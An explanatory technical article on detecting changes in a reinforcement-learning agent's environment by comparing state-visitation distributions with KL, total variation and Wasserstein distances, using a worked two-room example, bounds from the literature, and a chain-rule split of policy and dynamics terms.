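# Detecting environmental change by comparing state-visitation distributions with KL and Wasserstein divergences

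## States, policies and the two distances

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot arm or a trading program, acts repeatedly in an environment and learns from the results. Most of its algorithms assume that an action in a given situation always has the same chances of leading to each outcome. In practice, joints stiffen, floors get wet and prices start to move differently. Environmental change detection is the task of identifying such changes from data. One method records the situations the agent ends up in during an earlier period and a recent one, then measures how much the two records differ. Two common measures of this difference are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the Wasserstein distance.

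People who run an agent have a practical reason to detect changes in its environment. A decision rule that was optimal before a change may be suboptimal or invalid after it, as Lee and Shim (2025) point out in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*. *Position* (2026), a paper on agents in deployment, simulates a small case called the Rusting Pendulum. The agent must swing a rod upright by applying torque at its hinge, and friction in the hinge grows with time. A controller trained at low friction has never learned to apply the larger torques that a rusty hinge requires, so its performance falls. Such decline can be hard to see at first. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, imitates lubricant loss and joint stiffening with a fault that grows over 200 steps, and the early steps look almost exactly like normal operation.

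*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, gives a good reason to detect changes even when an agent keeps learning and might adapt by itself. A loose camera mount needs repair and recalibration, whereas repeated failure on a bottle cap of a new shape may call for more training. A robot that retrains on every deviation may learn to compensate for a machine that is wearing out, so its owner discovers the wear late.

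### The decision process and the policy

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), also called the dynamics. At each step the agent observes its state s, takes an action a, receives a reward and moves to a next state s′ drawn from the transition probabilities. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent's rule for acting is its policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability that it picks action a in state s.

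A world of two rooms is small enough to work through by hand. In room A the agent can choose "stay" or "go", and neither action is reliable. After "stay" it leaves the room anyway with probability 0.05; after "go" it leaves with probability 0.55. The policy picks "go" 10% of the time. In room B the agent leaves with probability 0.3 whatever it does. Its overall chance of leaving A at any step is therefore

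0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.1.

Belomestny and colleagues write the same averaging for any number of states as P_π(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a). Once the policy is fixed, the transition probabilities no longer depend on the action, so the result is an ordinary Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities.

Now suppose the floor of room A warps, so the agent slides out more easily. The chance of leaving A rises by 0.2 under either action, to 0.25 after "stay" and 0.75 after "go". The agent still picks "go" 10% of the time, but it now leaves A with probability 0.3.

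*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists transition dynamics as one of five sources of change, along with the distribution of starting states, how the agent observes its state, how its policy turns into executed actions, and the rewards. It classes a difference in visited states as an observed effect of a change, not a source. A detector based on state visits therefore measures the effect, and identifying the source takes further work.

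### The visitation distribution

The visitation distribution, also called the occupancy measure, gives the share of time that an agent following a given policy spends in each state. It comes in two forms.

The long-run form is the share of time spent in each state as the number of steps grows without limit. With two rooms, the agent must leave A as often as it enters it over a long run. If it leaves A with probability p and B with probability q, the shares are therefore q/(p+q) for A and p/(p+q) for B. Lorig (2026) derives this result in *An Introduction to Applied Probability and Stochastic Processes*. Room A's share is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 before the change and 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 afterwards.

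| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of leaving A after "stay" | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Chance of leaving A after "go" | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Chance of leaving A under the policy | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Chance of leaving B | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Long-run share of time in A | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Long-run share of time in B | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Lorig also states the theorem that, for such chains, the average time between visits to a state is one divided by the state's long-run share. The agent would therefore visit room B every four steps on average before the change and every two steps after it.

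The long-run form is the same for every starting point if the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Otherwise, it may depend on where the agent starts. One of Lorig's examples has six states, including two pairs that the process can enter but never leave, so its long-run distribution depends on which pair it enters. In the two-room example, the agent can always leave either room. Before the change, if the agent starts in A, its probability of being in A approaches 0.75, and the gap is multiplied by 0.6 at every step. After ten steps the gap is below 0.002.

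The discounted form gives more weight to early steps. Lee, Sun and Abbeel (2025), in *SEMDICE*, define it as

d(s) = (1−γ) Σ γ^t Pr(s_t = s),

where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, Pr(s_t = s) is the probability of being in state s at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The factor (1−γ) makes the weights add up to one. There is a concrete way to read the formula. Imagine that at every step, including the very first, the run ends with probability 1−γ. Then d(s) is the chance that the agent is in state s when the run ends.

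Because early steps count for more, the starting state matters. With γ = 0.9 and a start in room A, the discounted share of A is 0.80 before the change and 0.58 after it. With γ = 0.99 the shares are 0.76 and 0.51, close to the long-run values. If the agent starts in room B instead, with γ = 0.9 and the environment unchanged, the share of A is 0.59. Changing only the starting room therefore has almost the same effect on the share of A as the warped floor, so discounted distributions are comparable only between runs that start in the same way.

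The state-action visitation distribution gives the share of time the agent spends on each pair of state and action. Under a fixed policy it is d(s, a) = d(s) π(a | s). In the long run, the share for (A, "stay") falls from 0.675 before the change to 0.45 after it, and the share for (A, "go") falls from 0.075 to 0.05. The ratio between the two actions remains nine to one because it depends only on the policy, which has not changed. This makes the state-action distribution useful when the policy itself may have changed.

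### Three ways to compare two distributions

The KL divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) ln [P(s) / Q(s)],

the average, under P, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is zero when P and Q agree everywhere and positive otherwise. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

For the two rooms, take P as the distribution after the change and Q as the one before. A visit to A contributes ln(0.5/0.75) = −0.405, because finding the agent in A speaks slightly for the old environment. A visit to B contributes ln(0.5/0.25) = +0.693. After the change the agent spends half its time in each room, so the average is

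KL(after‖before) = 0.5 × (−0.405) + 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.144 nats.

*Measuring the Arrow of Time* (2026), a paper on time series, describes this divergence as the rate at which evidence accumulates. If the data come from P, each observation adds KL(P‖Q) on average to the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the data are under P than under Q. At 0.144 nats per observation, about 21 independent observations give odds of twenty to one in favour of a change. Successive positions of a moving agent are not independent, which is one of several complications in estimating the divergence from samples.

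KL divergence is not symmetric, and the same log ratio explains why. *Beyond the Kullback–Leibler divergence* (2026) notes that the log ratio averages KL(P‖Q) when the data come from P and −KL(Q‖P) when they come from Q. In the unchanged environment the agent spends three quarters of its time in A, so the log ratio averages 0.75 × (−0.405) + 0.25 × 0.693 = −0.131, and KL(before‖after) is 0.131 nats. Evidence for a change builds up at the larger rate, 0.144, once the change has happened, while evidence against it builds up at 0.131 as long as nothing has changed.

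The difference between the two directions of KL is slight in the two-room example, but it can be infinite. Suppose that after the change the agent also spends 1% of its time in a cupboard it never entered before, and splits the rest evenly between the rooms. KL(after‖before) is now infinite, because the formula divides by the cupboard's old probability of zero, while KL(before‖after) is only 0.141. *A Note on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Discretized Empirical Distributions* (2026) gives the general rule that KL(P‖Q) is infinite whenever P gives positive probability to a state outside the support of Q, which is the set of states to which Q gives positive probability. An infinite value makes sense if the cupboard was truly unreachable in the old environment, because a single sighting there would prove that the environment had changed. With real data, however, the old probability may be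 zero only because nobody watched for long enough.

Total variation distance is simpler. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, here ½ (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25, and it equals the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. It is symmetric and never exceeds 1. By Pinsker's inequality, it is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. For the two rooms, that bound is 0.27 in one direction and 0.26 in the other, close to the true value of 0.25.

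Neither measure takes account of where the states are. For total variation, Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024) make the point in *Statistical Optimal Transport*: the measure registers that two points differ and ignores how far apart they lie. Wasserstein distance adds the missing geography. The idea goes back to a problem that Gaspard Monge posed in 1781, of moving a pile of sand into a ditch with the least total carrying. Treat one distribution as the pile and the other as the ditch. A transport plan T(s, s′) states how much probability travels from s to s′; it must take exactly P(s) out of each state and deliver exactly Q(s′) to each. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the cost of the cheapest plan,

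W₁(P, Q) = min over T of Σ T(s, s′) c(s, s′),

where c(s, s′) is the ground metric, the distance between individual states.

In the two rooms, the optimal plan leaves half the probability in A and a quarter in B, and moves the remaining quarter from A to B. If the rooms are 1 apart, the Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. If they are 10 apart, it is 2.5, while KL divergence and total variation don't change. The result also depends on the order p, which is 1 here. Chewi and colleagues define a family of distances W_p, in which W_p averages the p-th power of the distance moved and then takes the p-th root. With the rooms 1 apart, the Wasserstein-2 distance between the same two distributions is 0.5.

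Wasserstein distance is a metric: it is symmetric, and the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. KL divergence has neither property. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) says that KL is not a true distance but still calls it "the right way of measuring distances between probability distributions". That is fair for weighing evidence, but KL poorly describes what an operator may care about. If a robot arm always came to rest at exactly one point and now always rests a centimetre to the left, the Wasserstein distance is one centimetre. KL divergence is infinite in both directions, and would also be infinite if the arm had ended up across the room.

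A drawback of the Wasserstein distance is that someone must choose the ground metric, which determines the distance's units. Measuring the rooms in decimetres instead of metres multiplies the distance by ten without adding any evidence of change. A raw value of 2.5 therefore cannot be judged large or small without knowing how much the distance fluctuates when the environment has not changed.

A large distance does not prove harm either. In *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Qian, Storkey and He (2026) study how much worse an agent's decisions become when the environment differs from the one it trained in. Assuming that the value of a state varies smoothly with the state, they prove an upper limit on the part of this decline caused by the change in environment. The limit grows with the Wasserstein-1 distance between the old and new transition probabilities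 and with the square of the episode length. Because it is only an upper limit, it guarantees that a small change does limited damage, but a large change may still do none.

### Detecting a change without a model

A transition model is an estimate of the transition probabilities. Belomestny and colleagues call an agent model-based if it builds such a model and plans with it, and model-free if it learns directly from experience which actions lead to reward. A detector is likewise model-free if it looks for a change in the environment without estimating the transition probabilities. Lee and Shim classify the comparison of visitation distributions by KL or Wasserstein distance as model-free. Such a detector can monitor either kind of agent.

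Skipping the model leaves far fewer numbers to estimate. With n states and m actions, a full table of transition probabilities has n × m × (n−1) free numbers, while a visitation distribution has n−1. That is four versus one for the two rooms, and 39,600 versus 99 for 100 states and four actions.

In outline, the operator collects a reference window of states from a period of normal running and a current window of recent states, replacing images or long vectors with shorter descriptions where necessary. After checking that the policy has not changed, the operator estimates a distance between the two windows and determines how large a distance chance alone would produce. The detector in *A Behavior-Aware Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2024) uses a permutation test on the Wasserstein distance for this last step. Such a test shuffles the pooled data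 between the windows many times, recomputes the distance after each shuffle, and raises the alarm if the original distance exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones.

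## How a change in the environment shows in the visited states without a transition model

When the floor of room A warped, two transition probabilities changed, which changed the share of time the agent spent in each room. One equation relates the transition probabilities to these shares, and it determines most of what an operator can and cannot learn from counting visits.

### The flow equation

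An agent is in a given state either because it started there or because it moved there one step ago, possibly from the same state. Metelli, Mutti and Restelli (2018), in *Configurable Markov Decision Processes*, write this as an equation for the discounted visitation distribution:

d(s′) = (1−γ) ρ(s′) + γ Σ_s d(s) P_π(s′ | s).

Here ρ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and P_π(s′ | s) is the chance of moving from s to s′ after averaging over the policy's actions. The sum adds up the traffic into s′, so this is the flow equation. For an agent that starts in room A with γ = 0.9, it reads

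d(A) = 0.1 + 0.9 × [0.9 d(A) + 0.3 d(B)],

and since the two shares add up to one, d(A) is 0.80. After the floor warps, the chance of remaining in A is 0.7 instead of 0.9, and the solution drops to 0.58. In the long-run form the starting term disappears and γ becomes 1: the share of time in each state equals the traffic into it.

Metelli (2024), in *Performance Improvement Bounds for Lipschitz Configurable Markov Decision Processes*, lists other ways to write the same distribution. One is the series

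d = (1−γ) (ρ + γ ρP_π + γ² ρP_π² + …),

where ρP_π² is the distribution over states after two steps, and so on. Every transition on every route the agent takes has already gone into this sum.

The visitation distribution depends only on the starting distribution, the policy and the transition probabilities. If the first two are the same in both periods and the visitation distributions differ, the transition probabilities must have changed. A detector can find this change without a transition model because the share of steps the agent spends in each state estimates the visitation distribution directly. With a model, an operator would have to estimate the transition probabilities for each period and solve the flow equation twice before comparing the results. Suppose the agent spends 3,000 steps in A and 1,000 in B during the reference window, then 2,000 in each during the current window. The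 operator can compare the shares, 75% and 25% against 50% and 50%, using the KL or Wasserstein formula. For the discounted form, the operator restarts the agent many times and gives a visit at step t the weight γ^t.

### The price of skipping the model

Visits take time to settle into a new pattern. After the floor warps, the gap between the agent's probability of being in A and the new long-run share of time spent there, 0.50, is multiplied by 0.4 at every step. The probability falls from 0.75 to 0.60, 0.54 and 0.52, so it nearly settles within three steps.

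Now suppose every move between the rooms is a hundred times rarer. The chance of leaving A rises from 0.001 to 0.003, and the chance of leaving B is 0.003 throughout. The long-run shares are the same as before, but the gap takes about 115 steps to halve. An agent that is in A when the change happens has a 74% chance of staying there for the next 100 steps, so a window of that length would usually include only one room.

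*A Kernel Two-sample Test for Dynamical Systems* (2020) presents a test that compares two systems from their trajectories without fitting model parameters. The test must still estimate how fast each system mixes, meaning how quickly its state stops depending on where it started. The paper argues against assuming a speed, because some systems violate the usual assumptions. In one experiment, the test beat standard baselines at identifying which trajectories were recorded with a knee orthosis attached.

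Long-run visit counts also cannot identify which transition changed. Suppose the chance of leaving A is 0.1 and the chance of leaving B is 0.3, so the share of time in A is 0.75. That share falls to 0.5 if the chance of leaving A rises to 0.3 or if the chance of leaving B drops to 0.1. The first change might come from a warped floor and the second from a sticking door, which need different repairs.

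### How far the visits can move

Metelli, Mutti and Restelli studied environments that someone can adjust, such as a car whose driver chooses the tyres, and asked how much an adjustment could disturb the agent's behaviour. Their answer applies equally to detecting change, because the mathematics is the same whether or not the change was deliberate.

Take the flow equation in the old and the new environment, with the same policy and the same starting distribution, and subtract one from the other. The starting terms cancel, which leaves

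d_new − d_old = γ d_old (P_new − P_old) + γ (d_new − d_old) P_new.

P_old and P_new are the transition probabilities averaged over the policy's actions, and a product such as dP means Σ_s d(s) P(s′ | s). The first term on the right is the difference that the changed transitions introduce in one step. The second is the difference from earlier steps, carried forward by the new environment.

Now measure both sides in total variation. Carrying two distributions forward through the same transition probabilities can bring them together but never push them further apart, so the second term is at most γ times the distance on the left. Write D for the average change in the transition probabilities,

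D = Σ_s d_old(s) TV(P_new(· | s), P_old(· | s)).

Then TV(d_new, d_old) ≤ γD + γ TV(d_new, d_old), and rearranging gives

TV(d_new, d_old) ≤ γ/(1−γ) × D.

Metelli and colleagues state the result for the plain sum of absolute differences, which doubles both sides. The bound also holds if D compares the transition probabilities separately for each action and then averages over the policy's actions, because this cannot make D smaller.

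The average in D runs over the old visits, so a change in a state where the agent spent a thousandth of its time has a weight of one thousandth. Metelli and colleagues contrast this with an earlier bound for changed policies, which used the largest difference in any state and could be large because of states the agent rarely visited.

The bound is uninformative in the two-room example. With γ = 0.9 and a start in A, D is 0.80 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the bound is nine times that, or 1.45, but total variation cannot exceed 1. The actual total variation between the visitation distributions was 0.23.

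The inequality is more useful when rearranged as a lower bound on D, which is at least (1−γ)/γ times the distance between the visitation distributions. If that distance is 0.23, the transitions the agent used must have changed by at least 0.025 on average. The true figure is 0.16, so the bound is loose, but it can be computed without transition data as long as the policy is unchanged. Jin and Montana (2025), in *Partial Action Replacement*, derive a bound with the same factor γ/(1−γ) for the opposite case, in which the environment stays the same and agents' policies change.

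KL divergence has a bound of the same form. KL(d_new‖d_old) is at most γ/(1−γ) times the average of KL(P_new‖P_old), this time over the new visits. The bound holds because, in a run that ends with probability 1−γ at every step, the last state cannot provide more evidence about the environment than the whole run does. In the two rooms, the divergence is 0.13 nats and the bound is 0.80. The bound is infinite if the change makes a previously impossible move possible in a state the agent visits.

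### What the factor 1/(1−γ) does to small changes

The factor 1/(1−γ) is the average number of states in such a run, which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The changed transitions can divert the agent at each further step, so a tiny change per step can add up. Mutti, Mancassola and Restelli (2021), in *Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning in Multiple Environments*, prove the equivalent result for a window of T steps, where the factor is T.

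How much small changes add up depends on how long the agent stays diverted. Lobel and Parr (2024) give the extreme case in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. In the old environment, the agent starts in the first of two states and stays there forever. In the new environment, it moves to the second state with probability δ at each step and never returns. With δ = 0.001 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the second state's share of discounted visits rises from 0 to 9%.

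The simulation lemma is a standard result on how wrong an agent's reward predictions can be when its transition model is wrong. It also applies to state visits. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total variation distance between the visitation distributions under the true and incorrect models equals 1−γ times the largest possible prediction error, where γ is the discount factor.

Lobel and Parr track the overlap, the probability that the two environments' state distributions have in common. If no state's transition probabilities change by more than δ in total variation, at least a fraction 1−δ of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps at least (1−δ)^t remains. Adding up the steps with their discounted weights gives

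TV(d_new, d_old) ≤ γδ / (1 − γ + γδ).

This limit never exceeds 1, and the leak reaches the limit exactly. For γ = 0.99, the next table compares the limit with the straight-line bound and with the result in the two rooms when the chance of leaving A rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + δ.

| Change per step, δ | Straight-line bound, γδ/(1−γ) | Movement in the leak example | Movement in the two rooms, starting in A |
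|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.090 | 0.0018 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.91 | 0.15 |

Lobel and Parr show that no linear bound can be tighter than this one for very small changes. When δ reaches 1−γ, the bound is about twice as large as it should be, because it counts the same diverted probability repeatedly. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites their work as evidence that sharper analysis of such bounds will not remove the dependence on the horizon.

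For a detector, the contrast between the last two columns matters more. A change of one in a thousand shifts the visitation distribution fifty times as far in the leak as in the two rooms. If a robot very occasionally falls into a pit and stays there, its visitation distribution soon looks visibly different, but equally frequent stumbles barely change the distribution if the robot recovers from each within a few steps.

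### The Wasserstein bound

The total variation bound allows for leftovers that never fade. The Wasserstein version can take fading into account, at the cost of a condition on the new environment. There must be a number L such that, for every two states s and r,

W₁(P_new(· | s), P_new(· | r)) ≤ L × c(s, r).

This is a Lipschitz condition, a limit on how sharply an output can respond to its input. If two copies of the agent are a centimetre apart, the distributions of their next positions are at most L centimetres apart. Provided that γL is below 1,

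W₁(d_new, d_old) ≤ γ/(1−γL) × Σ_s d_old(s) W₁(P_new(· | s), P_old(· | s)).

The derivation follows the same steps as before, except that carrying a leftover difference forward multiplies it by at most L. Metelli sets L = L_p(1 + L_π), where L_p limits how sharply the next state responds to the current state and action, and L_π limits how sharply the policy's choice of action responds to the state. These limits need to hold only in the new environment. Because Wasserstein distance is symmetric, one can instead swap the two environments and require the limits only in the old one.

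In the two rooms, which are 1 apart, the agent's next position after the floor has warped is A with probability 0.7 from A and 0.3 from B. These probabilities differ by 0.4, so L = 0.4. With γ = 0.9, the factor is 0.9/(1 − 0.36) = 1.41 instead of 9, and the limit is 0.226, exactly the distance the visits moved. The long-run limit, 0.75 × 0.2/(1 − 0.4) = 0.25, is also exact. In environments with more states, the limits need not be exact.

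If every two different states are 1 apart, Wasserstein-1 distance equals total variation, as Metelli notes and Jin and Montana also note. L is then at most 1, and setting it to 1 gives back the factor γ/(1−γ). The total variation bound is thus the special case that treats all different states as equally far apart and assumes the worst case, in which differences between state distributions do not shrink from one step to the next.

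Taking the distance between states into account helps most when a change shifts the agent slightly. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, consider an action that moves the agent a distance c₁ to the left or right at random. If the distance changes to c₂, the possible landing points no longer coincide. KL divergence is then infinite, as it was for the robot arm that came to rest a centimetre to the left. Total variation can reach 1, so neither bound limits how much the visitation distribution can change. The Wasserstein distance, however, is |c₁ − c₂|. If a step of 10 cm becomes 10.1 cm, and something pulls the agent back towards the centre so that L = 0.5, then with γ = 0.99 the visitation distribution can move by at most 0.2 cm.

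The condition on L can fail. Asadi and colleagues bound the distance after n steps by Δ(1 + K + … + K^(n−1)), where Δ is the largest one-step difference and K corresponds to L. The sum levels off if K is below 1, grows linearly if K equals 1 and grows exponentially if K is above 1. In their example of a small grid with an obstacle, one move can double the distance between two neighbouring positions, because the obstacle blocks the agent in one square but not in the next. With L = 2, the discounted bound would hold only for γ below 0.5, which means an average run of fewer than two states. Mutti and colleagues require L below 1 in their version for a window of T steps, which has the factor (1 − L^T)/(1 − L) and uses the largest transition difference instead of the average.

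### Changes that leave the visits where they were

These bounds all limit how far the visitation distribution can move when the dynamics change, but they do not guarantee that it moves at all. The subtracted flow equation shows that the distribution stays the same exactly when d_old (P_new − P_old) is zero, which means that for every state, any extra arrivals from some states make up for lost arrivals from others.

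A change in the environment can leave the state-visitation distribution unchanged. Suppose an agent moves between two rooms, A and B, and its chance of leaving A at each step rises from 0.1 to 0.2 while its chance of leaving B rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The long-run share of time in A was 0.3/0.4 and is now 0.6/0.8, both equal to 0.75. The KL divergence between the old and new distributions is therefore zero, as is the Wasserstein distance under any ground metric. But the agent now crosses between the rooms twice as often, which changes the shares of consecutive state pairs.

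| State now, state next | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.675 | 0.600 |
| A, B | 0.075 | 0.150 |
| B, A | 0.075 | 0.150 |
| B, B | 0.175 | 0.100 |

The KL divergence of the "after" column from the "before" column is 0.081 nats. Any change that speeds up or slows down all moves by the same factor leaves the long-run visit distribution unchanged. The discounted distribution changes slightly if the agent starts in A. With γ = 0.9, A's share falls from 0.80 to 0.78 because the agent settles into its usual pattern sooner.

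Different dynamics can produce the same distribution of visited states. Botvinick-Greenhouse, Martin and Yang (2024) illustrate this in *Invariant Measures in Time-Delay Coordinates for Unique Dynamical System Identification* with a point that moves by the same amounts at every step across a square whose opposite edges join. Four different choices of these amounts give the same distribution of positions, but the distributions of successive readings all differ.

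They also fitted a neural network with more than 10,000 parameters to the Lorenz-63 system, a standard example of chaos. When they matched only the distribution of states, the fit converged to the identity map, which leaves every point where it is and so preserves every distribution. When they matched successive readings as well, the reconstruction was accurate. For smooth deterministic systems, they prove that if the distributions of enough successive readings agree, the two systems are the same up to a continuous change of coordinates. The theorem requires a reading that is informative about the state, and more than twice as many successive readings as the dimension of the region the system visits.

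If the operator can fully observe the states of a Markov chain, the frequencies of pairs of consecutive states are enough to recover the transition probabilities. Each probability is the frequency of a pair divided by the frequency of its first state. Detectors that track transitions use this information, but they must estimate many more numbers than detectors that track only state visits.

Reversing a cycle leaves the state-visitation distribution unchanged for a similar reason. If an agent moves around a ring of three rooms, clockwise with probability 0.8 and anticlockwise with probability 0.2, it spends a third of its time in each room. This remains true if a change in the environment, such as a conveyor reversing, swaps the two probabilities. But the KL divergence between the old and new distributions of consecutive state pairs is 0.83 nats, ten times as large as when the two-room agent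 doubled its pace.

Some changes can't be detected even from the pairs of states. In the original two-room example, the agent leaves A with probability 0.05 after "stay" and 0.55 after "go", and it picks "go" 10% of the time. If a fault makes both probabilities 0.10, the agent loses all control over when it leaves A, but its overall chance of leaving is still 0.10. The visits, the pairs of states and the shares of each state and action therefore stay the same. Only records that link each action to the state that followed it would reveal the fault.

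A change in reward doesn't alter the visited states while the policy is fixed, because the flow equation contains no reward term. If room B stops giving reward, an agent with a fixed policy still spends a quarter of its time there. If the agent is still learning, the change will eventually show in its visits, but only after its policy has changed. *Tracking Drift* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that, for learning agents, a drift in rewards or dynamics can substantially change the best policy without producing highly novel states, and novel states can appear without a drift of comparable size.

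Finally, a change does not affect the visited states if it occurs only in states the agent never visits or under actions it never takes, because these have zero weight in d_old. A change to a rarely taken action has only a slight effect. If the warped floor affected "go" alone, raising its chance of leaving A from 0.55 to 0.75, the share of A would fall only from 0.75 to 0.71. If a staircase collapsed in a wing the agent never enters, no number of visits elsewhere would reveal it, and the operator would find out only after the policy, or a deliberate detour, sent the agent there.

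## Separating a changed environment from a changed policy

A difference in visited states points to the environment only if the agent starts in the same way and follows the same policy in both periods. An agent that is still learning changes its policy all the time. In the two-room example, the warped floor cut the share of time in room A from 0.75 to 0.5. Suppose instead that the floor is sound and the agent has learned to pick "go" in room A 50% of the time instead of 10%. Its chance of leaving A at any step becomes

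0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.3,

the same as on the warped floor, and its share of time in A is again 0.5. The KL divergence from the old visits is 0.144 nats in both cases, and the Wasserstein distance is 0.25. Pairs of consecutive rooms don't help either, because the agent leaves each room with probability 0.3 whichever change occurred. However long the operator watches the rooms, both explanations fit equally well.

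In their taxonomy, Wibowo and colleagues call a change a shift only if one of the mechanisms that generate the data has changed. Ordinary learning does not count, even though it changes how often the agent visits each state. They leave open the problem of inferring an unknown cause from changed visits. One of their examples shows the difficulty. An agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera image is mirrored. The image shows the left side 70% of the time in both periods, although two mechanisms have changed. Only the agent's own movements, which would also appear mirrored, could reveal the fault.

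*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of agents that learn from a record of past interactions, counts a change in the policy that collected the data as a separate source of non-stationarity. That makes sense for such agents, because records from a different policy can mislead them even if the environment is the same. Someone looking for a worn joint needs a narrower definition that covers only changes in the environment.

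### Why learning breaks the comparison

A statistical test for change has the null hypothesis that both windows of data come from the same distribution. The detector in *A Behavior-Aware Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* applies such a test to adjacent training epochs, although the agent updates its policy between them. It relies on the agent's behaviour being fairly stable once the policy has converged.

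Before then, the null hypothesis is usually false after every update. Suppose the agent in the two rooms raises its rate of "go" from 10% to 12%, which lowers its share of time in A from 0.75 to 0.73. With 4,400 independent visits in each window, a standard test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis about half the time. With ten times as many visits, it would reject it almost always. The rejection would be correct, since the two distributions do differ, but it would be a false alarm about the environment, which has not changed.

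One way to separate the two is to compare only data collected between consecutive policy updates. *Where to Intervene* (2025), a paper on selecting useful actions, treats such data as stationary if the environment is also stable. But this detector would miss any change that coincides with an update, and its windows could be no longer than the gap between updates.

Data collected under the current policy can still depend on older policies. In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, Lim and Yoo (2026) study training in many simulated environments at once, with only a short run in each between updates. The current policy chooses every action in a run, but the run begins where earlier policies left the agent. The state visits therefore differ from those the current policy would produce from a fresh start.

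An agent's policy can also change while its learned parameters stay the same. Wibowo and colleagues list lower numerical precision, network pruning and different hardware as changes that can alter how often the agent picks each action. An operator who wants to rule out a change of policy should compare the agent's actions in each state rather than its parameters.

### Splitting the divergence into three terms

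Actions and next states contain the information that visits lack. The probability of finding the agent in state s, taking action a and moving to s′ is

d(s) × π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a).

Divide this product for the new period by the same product for the old one. The logarithm of the result is a sum of three logarithms, one for each factor. Averaging over the new period's data gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

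KL(new‖old) = KL(d_new‖d_old)

+ Σ_s d_new(s) KL(π_new(· | s)‖π_old(· | s))

+ Σ_{s,a} d_new(s, a) KL(P_new(· | s, a)‖P_old(· | s, a)).

The three lines are the state term, the policy term and the dynamics term.

For the warped floor, the state term is 0.144 nats. The policy term is zero because the agent picks "go" 10% of the time in both periods. The chance of leaving A has risen from 0.05 to 0.25 after "stay", a divergence of 0.225 nats, and from 0.55 to 0.75 after "go", a divergence of 0.086 nats. In A, the agent now spends 45% of its total steps on "stay" and 5% on "go", so the dynamics term is 0.45 × 0.225 + 0.05 × 0.086 = 0.106 nats.

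For the agent that learned to pick "go" half the time, the state term is also 0.144, but the dynamics term is zero. Raising the probability of "go" from 10% to 50% gives a divergence of 0.511 nats, and the agent is in A half the time, so the policy term is 0.255. The table also includes two cases in which both the policy and the environment change.

| What changed | State term | Policy term | Dynamics term |
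|---|---|---|---|
| The floor warps | 0.144 | 0 | 0.106 |
| The agent picks "go" 50% of the time | 0.144 | 0.255 | 0 |
| Both of these | 0.313 | 0.192 | 0.058 |
| "Go" weakens, and the agent picks it more often | 0 | 0.033 | 0.019 |

When the floor warps by the same amount but the agent also changes its policy, the dynamics term is only 0.058. The agent now spends less time in A, and while there it picks "stay", the action whose outcome changed most, less often. The dynamics term therefore depends on the agent's current behaviour as well as the size of the fault.

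In the last row, "go" leads out of A with probability 0.30 instead of 0.55, and the agent compensates by picking it 20% of the time. Its overall chance of leaving A is still 0.1, so the state visits don't change. An agent that learns to work around a fault can therefore hide it completely from a detector that uses only state visits.

Separating a changed environment from a changed policy requires data on the next state. Luo, Ji and colleagues (2024) point out that state-action frequencies are enough to correct for a changed policy, but not when the dynamics have changed too. They make this point in *OMPO*, a method for learning from data produced by older policies or environments. In the two-room example, state-action frequencies give the state and policy terms, but the dynamics term also requires the next state.

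The result also depends on whether the log contains the actions the policy chose or the actions the robot carried out. Suppose a worn switch turns "stay" into "go" four times out of nine. In a log of executed actions, "go" makes up 50% of the entries, and the fault looks like a new policy, with a policy term of 0.255 and a dynamics term of zero. In a log of chosen actions, "go" still makes up 10%, but "stay" now leads out of A with probability 0.27, so the policy term is zero and the dynamics term is 0.120. Wibowo and colleagues use the chosen action, so they classify noise added after the choice as a change in the transitions. This suits fault detection, since an operator would want to find the worn switch.

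With multiple agents, the dynamics term can be positive even if the environment itself has not changed. When teammates or opponents change their policies, the effective transition probabilities change for everyone else, as *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

Calculating the dynamics term directly requires the transition probabilities for both periods, and therefore a transition model. An operator can avoid needing one by running a fixed policy, reweighting the old data or training classifiers.

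### Running a fixed probe policy

The operator can freeze one policy, run it while the environment is known to be normal, and run it again later. This makes the policy term zero. If the starting states also have the same distribution in both runs, any difference in state visitation beyond sampling noise comes from the environment.

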